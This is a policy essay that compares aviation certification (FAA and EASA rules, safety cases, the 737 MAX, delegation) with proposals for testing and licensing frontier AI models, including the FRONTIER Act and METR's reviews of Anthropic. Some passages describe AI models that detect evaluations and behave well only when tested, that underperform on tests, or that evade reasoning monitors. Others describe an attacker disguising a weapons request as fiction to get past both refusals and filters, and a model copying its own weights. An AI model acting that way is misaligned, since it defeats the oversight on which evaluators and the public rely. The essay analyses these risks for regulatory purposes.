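A developer might instead skip the engineering argument and rely on testing the finished model. If a system fails with probability *p* on each trial, the chance of *n* clean trials in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which for small *p* is very close to e^(−*np*). To be 95 per cent confident that the true failure rate is below *p*, a tester needs enough clean trials that a system failing at rate *p* would have at most a 5 per cent chance of passing them all. Setting e^(−*np*) equal to 0.05 gives *np* = ln 20, which is almost exactly 3,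 so the tester needs about 3/*p* clean trials.

Demonstrating a failure rate of one in a billion hours through testing would take 3 billion hours without a failure. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would need more than 340 years to log that many. A single failure would raise the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours. This is why aviation needs fault trees for its hardware and did not try to measure software directly.

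If an AI regulator tolerated one dangerous failure in 10 million conversations, a developer would need 30 million trials without one. The one-in-10-million figure is invented, because there is no record of AI catastrophes from which to derive a limit, as regulators did for airliners. A conversation may also be the wrong unit, since one user might ask for a recipe while another leaves a model running for days with access to a company's network.

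Running 30 million test conversations is feasible, because a developer can run thousands at once. At five cents each, they would cost $1.5 million, far less than training a leading model. Marking the results is harder. If a person took five minutes over each conversation, the job would take about 1,250 working years, so another model would have to do most of it. If that model missed half of the dangerous failures, the test would need twice as many conversations, or 60 million.

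One in 10 million is not a demanding standard for a popular product either. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about ten dangerous failures a day. To bring that down to one a year, the regulator would have to set the limit at about one in 36 billion, and the developer would need some 110 billion trials without a dangerous failure to show that the system met it. A test of 3,000 conversations with no such failures shows only that the failure rate is probably below one in 1,000.

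All these figures assume that the trials are independent and resemble real use. A developer that took 1,000 questions and reworded each of them 30,000 times would have 30 million trials, but it would have tested closer to 1,000 situations. Developers can manage this problem for ordinary use because they have records of what customers ask, but they may not be able to manage it for the dangers that worry legislators most.

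### Attackers and models that recognise tests

Someone who wants to misuse a model tries one approach after another until something works, and can then reuse it or post it online. Suppose an odd phrasing defeats a model's safeguards, and ordinary customers would stumble on it once in 10 billion conversations. Thirty million random trials would almost certainly miss it, but the failure rate could be close to 100 per cent for anyone who has read about it online. A low average failure rate would be accurate but useless for judging the risk of deliberate misuse.

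Testers should hire people to attack the model. This shows how much effort a successful attack took, which is useful to know but cannot be turned into a failure rate, because the next attacker may be cleverer or have a better tool.

The other difficulty is that a model may recognize a test and behave differently during it. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency revealed that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and reduced emissions while they ran. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, so the test results, though accurate, gave regulators almost no information about the cars in use. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software on purpose, but a language model can develop a similar ability, known as evaluation awareness, without anyone intending it, because tests often look artificial and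 models are good at noticing patterns.

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues asked models to tell which of 1,000 prompts and transcripts came from tests and which from real use. Given one of each, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would have rated the test as more test-like about 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for the human comparison group. Models have improved a great deal since. OpenAI's November 2026 system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, the safety document released with the model, reported more signs that the model knew when it was being evaluated, according to passages quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz. In some tests the model was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

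A model that recognises a test may behave exactly as it would have anyway, but a clean result cannot show whether it did or whether it behaved well only because it was being tested. Suppose a model always behaves well when it recognises a test, and it recognises 80 per cent of them. Then only 6 million of the 30 million trials provide any information about how it behaves otherwise, and the developer can claim a failure rate below one in 2 million at best. Even this assumes that the unrecognised tests are typical of real use. If the model recognises every test, no number of trials can establish its failure rate in real use.

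Developers can make tests more realistic, for example by running a new model on real customers' past conversations. I expect this to work fairly well for everyday failures such as bad medical advice. It works least well for rare and extreme situations, such as a chance to copy the model's own weights to an outside server, because there are few real examples to replay and an invented one is likely to look artificial.

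### Machine learning aboard aircraft

Aviation regulators face a milder version of this problem. Manufacturers want to use machine learning in aircraft, for instance to recognise a runway in a camera image. Such a network is much smaller than a frontier model and does only one job, and nothing would lead it to behave differently in a test. Regulators still have no settled way to certify it for the most critical functions.

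The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, dated July 2024, explains why AI has no number for what counts as safe enough. Conventional methods assume that a designer can account for every part of a design, but a neural network learns its behaviour from data, so engineers cannot trace each requirement to the code that meets it. The FAA concludes that its existing guidance on software and complex electronics is inadequate for such systems. Engineers may not be able to identify all the ways a network could fail, which would prevent them from completing the usual analysis of failures and their effects.

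The FAA has responded by moving slowly. It separates learned AI, which is fixed before it enters service, from learning AI, which continues to change in use. Each new version of a learned system must go through safety assurance again. The FAA expected basic research on learning systems to continue for more than three years. It wants companies to begin with functions whose failure would do little harm and work up to more critical ones. In 2024 it thought that agreed methods for highly critical learned systems might be possible in three to five years. It planned to publish papers on particular uses in early 2026 but set no date for general guidance. *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation*, published by Military & Aerospace Electronics in July 2026, described American and European regulators as still developing their guidance.

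The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has written more of its rules down. In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) sorts aviation AI into three levels by the role of the human user. Level 1 assists a person, level 2 works with a person and may act under supervision, and level 3 operates with little or no human intervention. EASA expects more evidence when the risk is higher and when people rely more on the output. A tool may not need its own approval if someone fully and independently checks all its output.

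EASA has already applied its early guidance to certification projects through special conditions, but formal rules are taking longer. In November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness, partly to bring aviation into line with the EU's AI Act. They cover levels 1 and 2 and leave generative AI for later, according to the trade site Unmanned Airspace. A second proposal would write the specifications into the rules for each branch of aviation. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported that by 10 September 2026 EASA had published neither that proposal nor its responses to comments on the first. In June 2026 EASA also published draft guidance on level 3 and on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward. Comments closed on 12 August.

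A 2026 amendment to the AI Act also moved the start date of obligations for AI used as a safety component in regulated products to August 2028, though civil aviation's AI requirements will come mainly from aviation law, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026).

The most concrete attempt at a standard comes from a joint committee on AI formed in 2019 by two industry bodies, SAE International in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides presented to the FAA that August, describes a narrow first edition. The standard will cover only systems that learn from labelled examples and do not change in service, and it will leave out information security and human factors. It stops at level C, so a manufacturer cannot use it for a function whose failure would be hazardous or catastrophic. Even so, a first ballot drew about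 1,800 comments. At the time of the slides, the committee was aiming to publish in June 2026. In late October, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed the document as a draft, with a target of 31 December.

After seven years of work, certification specialists have nearly finished a standard for simple, fixed networks in jobs where a failure would not kill anyone. Frontier models are vastly larger, and developers train them partly by reinforcement learning, which the standard's first edition excludes. The comparison is a little unfair to AI, because airliners have an extraordinarily good safety record and aviation can wait. Still, the FAA does not have a finished method that AI regulators or developers could borrow.

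Aviation has a workaround that may not be available for general-purpose models. Engineers can let a neural network steer an aircraft while a simple conventional program overrides any command that would bank it too steeply. They then need to prove only that the simple program works. The FAA lists this arrangement, called runtime assurance, among its research topics. It is promising because engineers can state the limits of safe flight in numbers. Nobody can write a comparably simple rule that separates a dangerous answer about virology from a student's revision notes. Developers use other AI models to filter out dangerous answers, and those models need assurance too.

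### Thresholds and safety cases

Without a failure rate, developers have turned to capability thresholds. A company names an ability that would make a model dangerous, tests for it, and promises stronger safeguards if the model has it. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help someone with basic technical training to make a biological or chemical weapon. A strength of this approach is that the company could act on its doubt without estimating the probability of an attack.

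In aviation's terms, when a model crosses a threshold, a regulator learns how severe a failure might be but not how probable it is. A result below the threshold is more informative, because a model that cannot design a pathogen will not do so by accident, but the result is only as good as the testers' effort to draw out the ability. They may have used poor prompts, or the model may have recognised the test and underperformed. A customer might also connect the model to better tools later. Thresholds also differ between companies. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), large developers would have to publish how they identify their thresholds and how they use a third party to assess the risk of crossing them, but they would still choose the thresholds themselves.

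Once a model has a dangerous ability, the argument for its safety has to rest on its safeguards. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Britain has required one from operators of offshore oil platforms since the aftermath of the 1988 Piper Alpha fire, which killed 167 people. *Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) describes several arguments that an AI developer could make. The simplest is that the model cannot cause a catastrophe. If it can, the developer can argue that outside controls would stop it, or that the model is trustworthy enough not to try.

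The argument that a model is unable to cause serious harm is the easiest to support, but it will be the first to fail as models become more capable. When METR, an outside evaluation group, agreed in October 2026 that the risk from Anthropic's models was low, it relied mainly on the models' limited capabilities. An argument that a model is trustworthy would hold for longer, but evaluation awareness, a model's ability to detect that it is being tested, weakens the most obvious evidence for it, good behaviour in tests.

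Arguments from control are the closest to a fault tree. Suppose a model refuses 99 per cent of requests for help with a weapon, and a separate filter catches 99 per cent of the dangerous answers that remain. If the two are independent, one request in 10,000 succeeds. But an attacker who disguises the request as a passage from a novel may get past both, particularly if the developer trained the filter on the same kind of data as the model. Defeating both safeguards this way would count as a single failure under the FAA's definition.

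This part of the aviation standard could transfer to AI even though the number cannot. A regulator could require that no single failure, including a single successful trick, be enough to cause a catastrophe. Testers could switch off each safeguard in turn to see whether the others hold, then look for an attack that defeats them all. They could never prove that no such attack exists, but they could reject a model if they found one, which a numerical threshold would not let them do.

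A safety case makes assumptions visible, so that a critic can say which step is weak. It cannot supply evidence that nobody has, and a long document can make missing evidence harder to notice. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people aboard. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the people who compiled its recently finished safety case had started from the belief that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had missed the hazard that destroyed it. An AI company under pressure to release a model would be tempted to start from the same belief, with a much shorter operating record to support it.

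The research on AI does not yet remove that risk. *Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* (2026) summarises a review of 329 publications on the safety of AI systems, which found many techniques, such as testing, fallback systems and limits on outputs, but no framework for combining them. The FAA is exploring an approach built on well-defined arguments, in which a company must show that a system has the right purpose, carries it out correctly, and does nothing else that is unacceptable. The agency calls this last requirement "innocuity" and considers it the largest challenge with AI, and it is even harder to meet for a model that can write almost anything.

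### Benefits against catastrophe

The FRONTIER Act instead sets a standard of "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". A developer meets it if its precautions are adequate to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The model's contribution must involve helping with a weapon, carrying out an attack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The FAA uses a lower threshold and calls a failure catastrophic if it kills two people.

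It is sensible to weigh an AI model's benefits against its risks, as drug regulators routinely do with medicines. Every useful technology carries some risk, and a regulator that considered only dangers might block a model that would have sped up the search for a cancer drug. A dangerous model with little to offer would rightly fail this test.

But the test sets no upper limit on risk. Take a model with expected benefits of $200 billion a year and a 1 per cent annual chance of causing $10 trillion in damage. Its expected loss is $100 billion a year, so on a plain reading it passes, although most people would not accept those odds. The FAA, by contrast, weighs costs and benefits when it writes a rule, but every design must then meet that rule, so Boeing cannot offset a weak hydraulic system with cheaper fares.

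Drug approval is a better precedent for the bill, but it relies on evidence that AI developers lack. A drug company measures benefits and side effects in trials, on patients who mostly stand to gain from the drug. The developer of a frontier model would have to forecast the benefits, and the probability of catastrophe could not be established from 30 million conversations. The people at risk might never have used the model. The definition also leaves open whether to count all of a model's benefits or only its advantage over models already on sale, and that choice could decide the result. If last month's model is nearly as good at finding drugs, the new one adds much less benefit to weigh against its dangers.

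Any numbers would come from the independent verification organisations that the bill would create. To get a licence, each organisation would propose its own benchmarks and methods, and the government would have to find every element of its plan adequate. One organisation might demand strong evidence that several safeguards work independently, while another might accept an economist's estimate of the benefits. Congress could narrow that gap without claiming to know a failure rate. It could keep the comparison of benefits and risks but bar its use for any model in which a single known failure could cause a catastrophe.

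## Who does the checking: regulators, company delegates and licensed private evaluators

Most of the people who check an American airliner against the FAA's requirements work for the company that makes it. In 2004 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that private individuals and firms carried out more than 90 per cent of the FAA's certification work. This practice, called delegation, saves money. In 2019 the FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, told senators that the FAA would need about 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion to do all the work itself. Delegation also lets people who know the design make decisions. An engineer who has spent ten years on Boeing's landing gear understands it better than an official who sees a new landing gear design every few years.

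An AI regulator would be even shorter of staff and expertise than aviation regulators are, so most proposals rely on people outside the agency to do at least some of the checking. Aviation regulators have delegated work this way for decades, and the 737 MAX shows how it can go wrong.

### How a company comes to act for the FAA

The FAA used to appoint individual engineers as its representatives. Many were on a manufacturer's payroll, but the FAA chose them and they dealt directly with its specialists. In 2005 the agency created the Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), under which it authorises a company instead. The company sets up a unit and chooses, pays and manages its members, following an FAA-approved manual. Boeing received its authorisation in 2009. During the certification of the 737 MAX its unit had roughly 1,500 members, and an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw them.

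Suppose Boeing tests a new landing-gear strut. A member of the unit reads the results and, if satisfied, signs a finding of compliance on the FAA's behalf. The FAA may never look at the test, but it decides which findings to delegate, inspects the unit's work and can withdraw the unit's authority. It also reserves some powers, such as writing special conditions, granting exemptions and issuing the type certificate.

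The engineer signs for the government but depends on Boeing for pay and promotion, which creates an obvious conflict of interest. FAA rules require the company to protect unit members from interference. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, which House investigators later obtained, 39 per cent of the members who responded said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it.

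### The software on the 737 MAX

The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward and higher on the wing. In some steep manoeuvres the engine housings generated lift, which made the control column feel lighter than the rules allow. To correct this, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which lowered the nose by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

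The first version of MCAS acted only when both the angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) and the g-force were high, and it could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, after test flights revealed similar handling problems at low speed, Boeing dropped the g-force condition and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. The software could also act again each time the pilots corrected it. It read only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, so one faulty sensor could now make it push the nose down repeatedly.

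According to a 2020 report by the Department of Transportation's inspector general, Boeing had presented MCAS to the FAA as a modification of an existing system that would seldom operate, and it sent the agency no certification documents detailing the 2016 change. The FAA's flight-test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers and the officials who decided how much training pilots needed told the inspector general that they did not.

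Boeing had a financial stake in the training decision because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator sessions for pilots moving from the older 737. In 2016 Boeing's chief technical pilot asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the agency agreed. That November he found in a simulator that MCAS operated at low speed. He wrote to a colleague that he had unknowingly lied to the regulators, but he did not correct what he had told them. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department worth over $2.5 billion, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA. A jury acquitted the chief technical pilot of fraud in 2022.

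In 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and judged the outcome catastrophic. The House transportation committee, which investigated the MAX for 18 months, found no evidence that Boeing had shared this result with the FAA, airlines or pilots.

On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air MAX took off from Jakarta with a replacement sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the crew lost control, and all 189 people aboard died. On 10 March 2019 a sensor on an Ethiopian Airlines MAX began giving false readings just after take-off from Addis Ababa. The crew cut the electric power to the stabiliser, as Boeing had advised after the first crash, but at that speed they could not move it back by hand. They restored the power, MCAS acted again, and the aircraft hit the ground six minutes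 into the flight, killing 157.

### Which failures were failures of delegation?

Relying on one sensor was bad engineering, and so was rating an unwanted activation as "major". But FAA guidance at the time allowed Boeing to assume that pilots would react quickly, and a government engineer following it might well have reached the same conclusion.

Government employees made the decision about pilot training rather than delegating it, but they relied on false information. A larger government staff would have been just as easy to mislead unless someone had shown them the simulator results or the engineering memos.

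Delegation made matters worse. According to the House committee, several members of Boeing's unit knew about the ten-second test and none told the FAA. The agency also delegated more of the work over time, from 28 of the project's 87 certification plans at the start to 79 by November 2016, the inspector general found. In 2019, an international panel with members from NASA, the FAA and nine foreign regulators concluded that the FAA knew too little about MCAS, and was too little involved, to judge independently whether Boeing's proposed checks were adequate.

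House investigators also described FAA managers siding with Boeing against the agency's own specialists, for instance over whether fragments of a burst engine could cut the 737 MAX's rudder cables. Those managers were government employees, so moving the checks inside the government would not have helped in these cases.

The Boeing 737 MAX case supports the usual lesson that companies should not check themselves, but it also shows that independent evaluators need access to more than what the company chooses to submit. Without that access, an independent AI evaluator would be in the same position as the FAA officials who approved the MAX pilots' training.

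### Delegation after the crashes

Congress responded with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about any safety-critical system that can act on the flight controls without a command from the pilot, and about later changes to it. The FAA must approve each person an airliner manufacturer picks for its certification unit. It must also check the assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates a finding on a critical design feature. Managers who interfere with a unit member's work risk a civil penalty.

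The law kept delegation, and pressure on delegates has continued. In February 2024 an expert panel created by the act reported that Boeing's reorganisation of its unit had made retaliation harder but had not ruled it out. In September 2025 the FAA proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million for a series of violations. The FAA said that in one of them an employee outside the unit pressed a member to sign off a 737 MAX that the member had already found non-compliant, so that Boeing could meet its delivery schedule.

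The FAA has nevertheless begun to delegate more work to Boeing again. It renewed the company's authorisation for three years from June 2025. It had stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates for individual MAX aircraft in 2019 and for 787s in 2022. At the end of September 2025 it let Boeing issue some of them again, alternating weeks with the FAA's own inspectors.

### Three ways to check an AI developer

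The main AI proposals take the checking out of the developer's hands, but they differ over who would choose the checkers.

| Arrangement | Who employs the checkers | Who chooses them | What the government decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing's ODA | Boeing | Boeing, with the FAA's approval | The type certificate, and any finding it has not delegated |
| Government evaluator | The government | The government | Under OpenAI's blueprint, nothing about release |
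| Anthropic's framework | An outside organisation | The developer, unless an agency assigns one | Whether the evaluator was fit for the job, and whether to seek penalties |
| FRONTIER Act | A licensed outside organisation | The developer, from among the licence holders | Who gets a licence, and whether to suspend a model in an emergency |

A government evaluator doesn't depend on AI companies for business and can draw on secret intelligence about attackers. Anthropic describes government evaluation as the ideal in its June 2026 framework, and suggests that a public agency could eventually supplement or replace private evaluators. But the government would have to compete for staff with some of the highest-paying companies in the world, and the politicians who oversee the agency may want it to approve a favoured company's model.

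Under Anthropic's nearer-term proposal, developers would engage the evaluators themselves. The evaluator would have no financial interest in the developer. It would see an unredacted copy of the latest risk report, use the most capable models and question the company. It would then publish a review of whether the report's reasoning was sound, whether the redactions were appropriate, and whether it disagreed about the level of risk. The developer could stop it from revealing confidential details but generally not from publishing criticism.

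### The licensed evaluators in the FRONTIER Act

The text before the U.S. House of Representatives would require a "very large frontier developer" to retain an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private body licensed by the Commerce Department to judge whether the developer's safety measures are adequate. A developer is very large if, over the previous 36 months, it and its affiliates took in more than $5 billion in gross revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development.

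The requirement to use an IVO applies only to laboratories that meet both tests, so a laboratory that spent $20 billion on a dangerous model but had few customers would be exempt. The responsible official, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, could raise the thresholds but not lower them.

Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over the same period would need an annual outside audit. The auditor would check only whether a company had followed its own published safety framework, so a company that followed a weak one would pass. An independent verification organization (IVO) would have to judge whether the framework was good enough.

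An applicant for a licence would have to propose its own methods, demonstrate its independence from the AI industry and show that its staff were qualified. Expert panels on particular risks could advise the Under Secretary. The bill leaves most of the conflict-of-interest rules to regulations due within 180 days of enactment, which must cover at least the IVO's funding, revenue, staff and leadership. For the annual audits, the bill itself bars the auditor and the developer from holding a financial interest in each other, and forbids payment that depends on the result. It does not repeat those bans for IVOs, where a biased verdict would do more damage, though Congress could add them in one sentence.

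The Under Secretary would have to revoke a licence on finding that:

- the IVO's plan was materially misleading or inaccurate;
- the IVO departed from the plan in a way that materially impaired its work;
- it lost its independence from the industry;
- models it had verified fell short of the act's standard for controlling catastrophic risk;
- new technology had made its methods obsolete;
- it had neglected its other duties under the act.

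An IVO accused of verifying a deficient model could defend itself by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix, and that the developer had failed to act. This gives evaluators a good reason to put the problems they find in writing.

Several of the bill's duties would have helped with the MAX. The developer would have to give its IVO timely access to people, records and systems, as well as finished documents. The IVO would report to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months, so the developer could not soften a finding before officials saw it. The developer would have 14 days to respond to recommended corrections, and the IVO would have seven more to judge whether the response was adequate. If the IVO learned something that undermined an earlier report, it would have seven days to report that too. An MCAS-style change late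 in development would fall under this rule if the IVO found out about it.

The bill would also make a licensed IVO immune from lawsuits over catastrophic harm from a model it had assessed. The only exception would be for deaths and serious injuries caused by wilful misconduct, which the victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. Without some protection, few small organisations could afford to assess a model that might cause billions of dollars in damage. But the immunity would cover careless work as well as honest mistakes, so the threat of losing a licence would be almost the only incentive for evaluators to be careful.

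### Evaluator shopping

A developer that chooses its own evaluator can look for a lenient one, which is called evaluator shopping and requires no bribery. Suppose a strict evaluator has a one-in-three chance of losing its client next year, while a lenient one has a one-in-a-hundred chance of a disaster exposing its poor work. The lenient firm will usually do better, and after a few years most of the surviving firms may be lenient. Credit-rating agencies had a similar problem before the 2008 financial crisis, when the banks that sold mortgage securities paid for the ratings and could switch agencies.

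In its framework, Anthropic acknowledges the danger and suggests that government agencies rate evaluators on criteria such as the rigour of their public reasoning. Highly rated evaluators could then be randomly assigned to developers, particularly when the stakes are high. A common industry fund or the government could pay evaluators, so that no single developer controlled their income.

A two-year trial in the Indian state of Gujarat provides good experimental evidence for combining these ideas. Factories there used to hire and pay the private auditors who measured their pollution. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state regulator to test a different system in a trial of 473 factories. For about half the factories, the regulator assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other inspectors repeat some of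 the measurements. Under the old system, auditors had reported a suspicious number of readings just below the legal limit. Auditors under the new system were 80 per cent less likely to pass a factory that was over the limit, and the factories cut their pollution.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much random assignment would achieve alone. An AI regulator would also find repeat measurements harder, because an inspector can put a probe in a chimney and get a number, while two competent evaluators may disagree about whether a model is deceptive. Still, the FRONTIER Act would allow a similar check, since the Under Secretary could order an extra assessment at any time to reproduce an IVO's findings. Doing this for a random sample of reports would make leniency riskier, although the bill doesn't require it and still lets developers choose their IVOs.

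Ratings look weaker on their own, because an agency can tell whether a report is well argued, but a well-argued report may still be wrong. Random assignment also needs several good evaluators to choose from, and each newly assigned one would have to spend weeks learning how the company works.

### What METR found at Anthropic

METR, the nonprofit evaluation group, has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports without any law requiring it. In March 2026, it disagreed with the company mainly over how well its misalignment tests would detect a model pursuing goals its developer did not intend (METR, 2026). In May, it found that another report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risk from automated research (METR, 2026). Anthropic prepared changes to both reports in response.

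In their October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) attributed the low risk much more to the models' limited abilities than to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

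This work is useful, and no one could have done it from the public report alone. It was also a light review. Jurkovic and colleagues had only the internal version of the report to work from, and Anthropic could redact their text or veto its publication. They say that the company made no redactions and that none of their conclusions changed. A less cooperative company could have vetoed publication, and the public might never have known about the review.

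In November METR published two pieces based on much greater access. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* described about 11 weeks of work with internal data and interviews with employees. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were getting better at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and believed that help from AI was a large part of the reason. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low. But it thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold, which was awkward for a company about to sell shares to the public.

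The greater access came with more secrecy. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, to protect information that could help other developers move faster. METR could state its main conclusions about risk and describe what was missing, but outsiders have to take much of the argument on trust.

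Some secrecy is unavoidable, since publishing a method for building stronger models faster could undermine safety. A law could let officials see what was redacted, a power no official had over METR's reviews. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary and the Attorney General could demand the complete report and supporting material. They and participating state attorneys general could also challenge redactions in the published version, and the Under Secretary would rule within 30 days.

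### Too few evaluators, and too close to the industry

The shortage of qualified evaluators is the most serious practical objection. Anthropic concedes in its framework that no mature system of independent evaluation exists. Companies have begun to build one voluntarily by giving outside evaluators the kind of inside access that Amodei's November plan would require. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had started work on these terms. In November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations, including METR and Apollo Research.

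These teams are small. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo's will have six people at OpenAI for four months. He welcomes the agreements but thinks they fall short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had promised. Six people working full time for four months put in about 4,000 hours. FAA staff spent 110,000 hours on the 737 MAX and still missed the danger in MCAS. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," said Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He pointed out that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners. Krell's firm sells security services and so has an interest in more auditing, but the comparison with the FAA's hours supports his claim.

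Supporters reply that evaluators will appear once there is steady demand for them. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build evaluation capacity, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). The FRONTIER Act would let an IVO hire specialist subcontractors while remaining responsible for their work, so one organisation would not need expertise in both virology and computer security. GAO would also report every year on the number of licensed IVOs, their capacity and their independence.

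But under the bill, a developer's duty to retain an IVO begins no earlier than a year after the Under Secretary first licenses one with room for a client. If no applicant qualified, or if the Under Secretary was slow to approve any, the largest developers would not have to get an independent assessment. Setting a fixed start date, and having a government evaluator step in if no IVO was available, would close this gap.

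Hiring quickly could also undermine independence. Anthropic is paying Accenture directly for now, though it says the money should come from pooled or government sources in the long term, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. On the day of the announcement, more than 100 researchers published a letter saying that evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the companies they examine. Accenture seems to fail that test, because in December 2025 it and Anthropic announced a joint business group to sell Claude to large firms and planned to train about 30,000 Accenture employees to use it.

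METR takes no pay from AI companies, though it accepts free access to their models. *The Straits Times* reports that David Sacks, a former White House adviser, questioned its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. SE Gyges argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that METR is too small and too close to the company, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared research centre which hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with such connections would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

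The point about authority is right, and only legislation can fix the problem. The point about closeness is harder to act on. METR's connections have evidently not stopped it from publishing critical reports that embarrassed Anthropic, but nobody can tell what it might have written without them. Very strict rules would also exclude many of the people who know how to test a frontier model, because they learned it at the companies or alongside their staff. It seems justified to ban evaluators from holding shares in developers, accepting contingent fees or having other business dealings with them. Barring everyone who has ever worked for a developer would probably exclude too many people, at least while evaluators are so scarce, and a cooling-off period would remove the worst conflicts.

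The same closeness could also lead to regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. Critics fear that today's leading developers would write the standard to suit themselves. These developers are already trying to influence the law. In Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin criticises Anthropic for giving Congress a draft bill that would have displaced significant parts of state law and set a very high bar for the government to block a model. Amodei replied that the company could have handled the matter better.

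Capture could produce rules so expensive to follow that new companies cannot compete. The FRONTIER Act's thresholds guard against this fairly well, since only companies with billions in revenue would have to hire an IVO. I think weak standards are the greater danger. IVOs would propose their own tests, many of the people able to design those tests would have worked at the leading companies, and the Under Secretary's office might not know enough to object. Aviation standards committees also include many manufacturers' engineers, but the FAA has its own specialists who can reject the committees' proposals if their managers allow it. An AI regulator would need enough specialists of its own to review the IVOs' plans critically and repeat some of their tests, even if it delegated everything else.

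## Control after approval: design changes, mandatory fixes and grounding

The FAA approves an aircraft's design by issuing a type certificate, but each aircraft must still be built to that design and kept safe for decades. The FAA therefore oversees factories through production certificates, reviews design changes, and orders repairs or grounds aircraft when a fault appears in service. An AI regulator would need similar powers from the start, because developers change their models far more often than Boeing changes its aircraft.

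### Four missing bolts

To get a production certificate, a manufacturer must show the FAA a quality system that controls its suppliers, inspections, records and any parts that do not match the drawings. The certificate has no expiry date, but the FAA can suspend or revoke it. Because the FAA has approved the quality system, it does not have to examine every part of every aircraft. The company checks that each aircraft conforms to the approved design before the aircraft receives its own airworthiness certificate.

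In autumn 2023 a 737 MAX 9 passed through this system without the four bolts that should have secured a door plug, a panel that fills an opening where some airlines need an extra exit. According to the NTSB's *Boeing's Inadequate 'Training, Guidance and Oversight' Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout* (2025), workers at Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington, opened the plug on 18 September to repair rivets and did not record this as required. Boeing's procedures allowed only certain technicians to close the plug, but none of them was working when someone closed it the next day. Because there was no record, no quality inspection followed. The plug moved gradually upwards over later flights, and on 5 January 2024 it blew out during an Alaska Airlines flight at 14,830 feet, six minutes after take-off from Portland, Oregon. Eight people suffered minor injuries.

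The FAA can issue an airworthiness directive when it finds an unsafe condition in one aircraft that is likely to exist or develop in others of the same design. It usually proposes the directive first, takes public comments and gives operators time to comply. After that, anyone who flies an aircraft that does not comply breaks the law on each flight.

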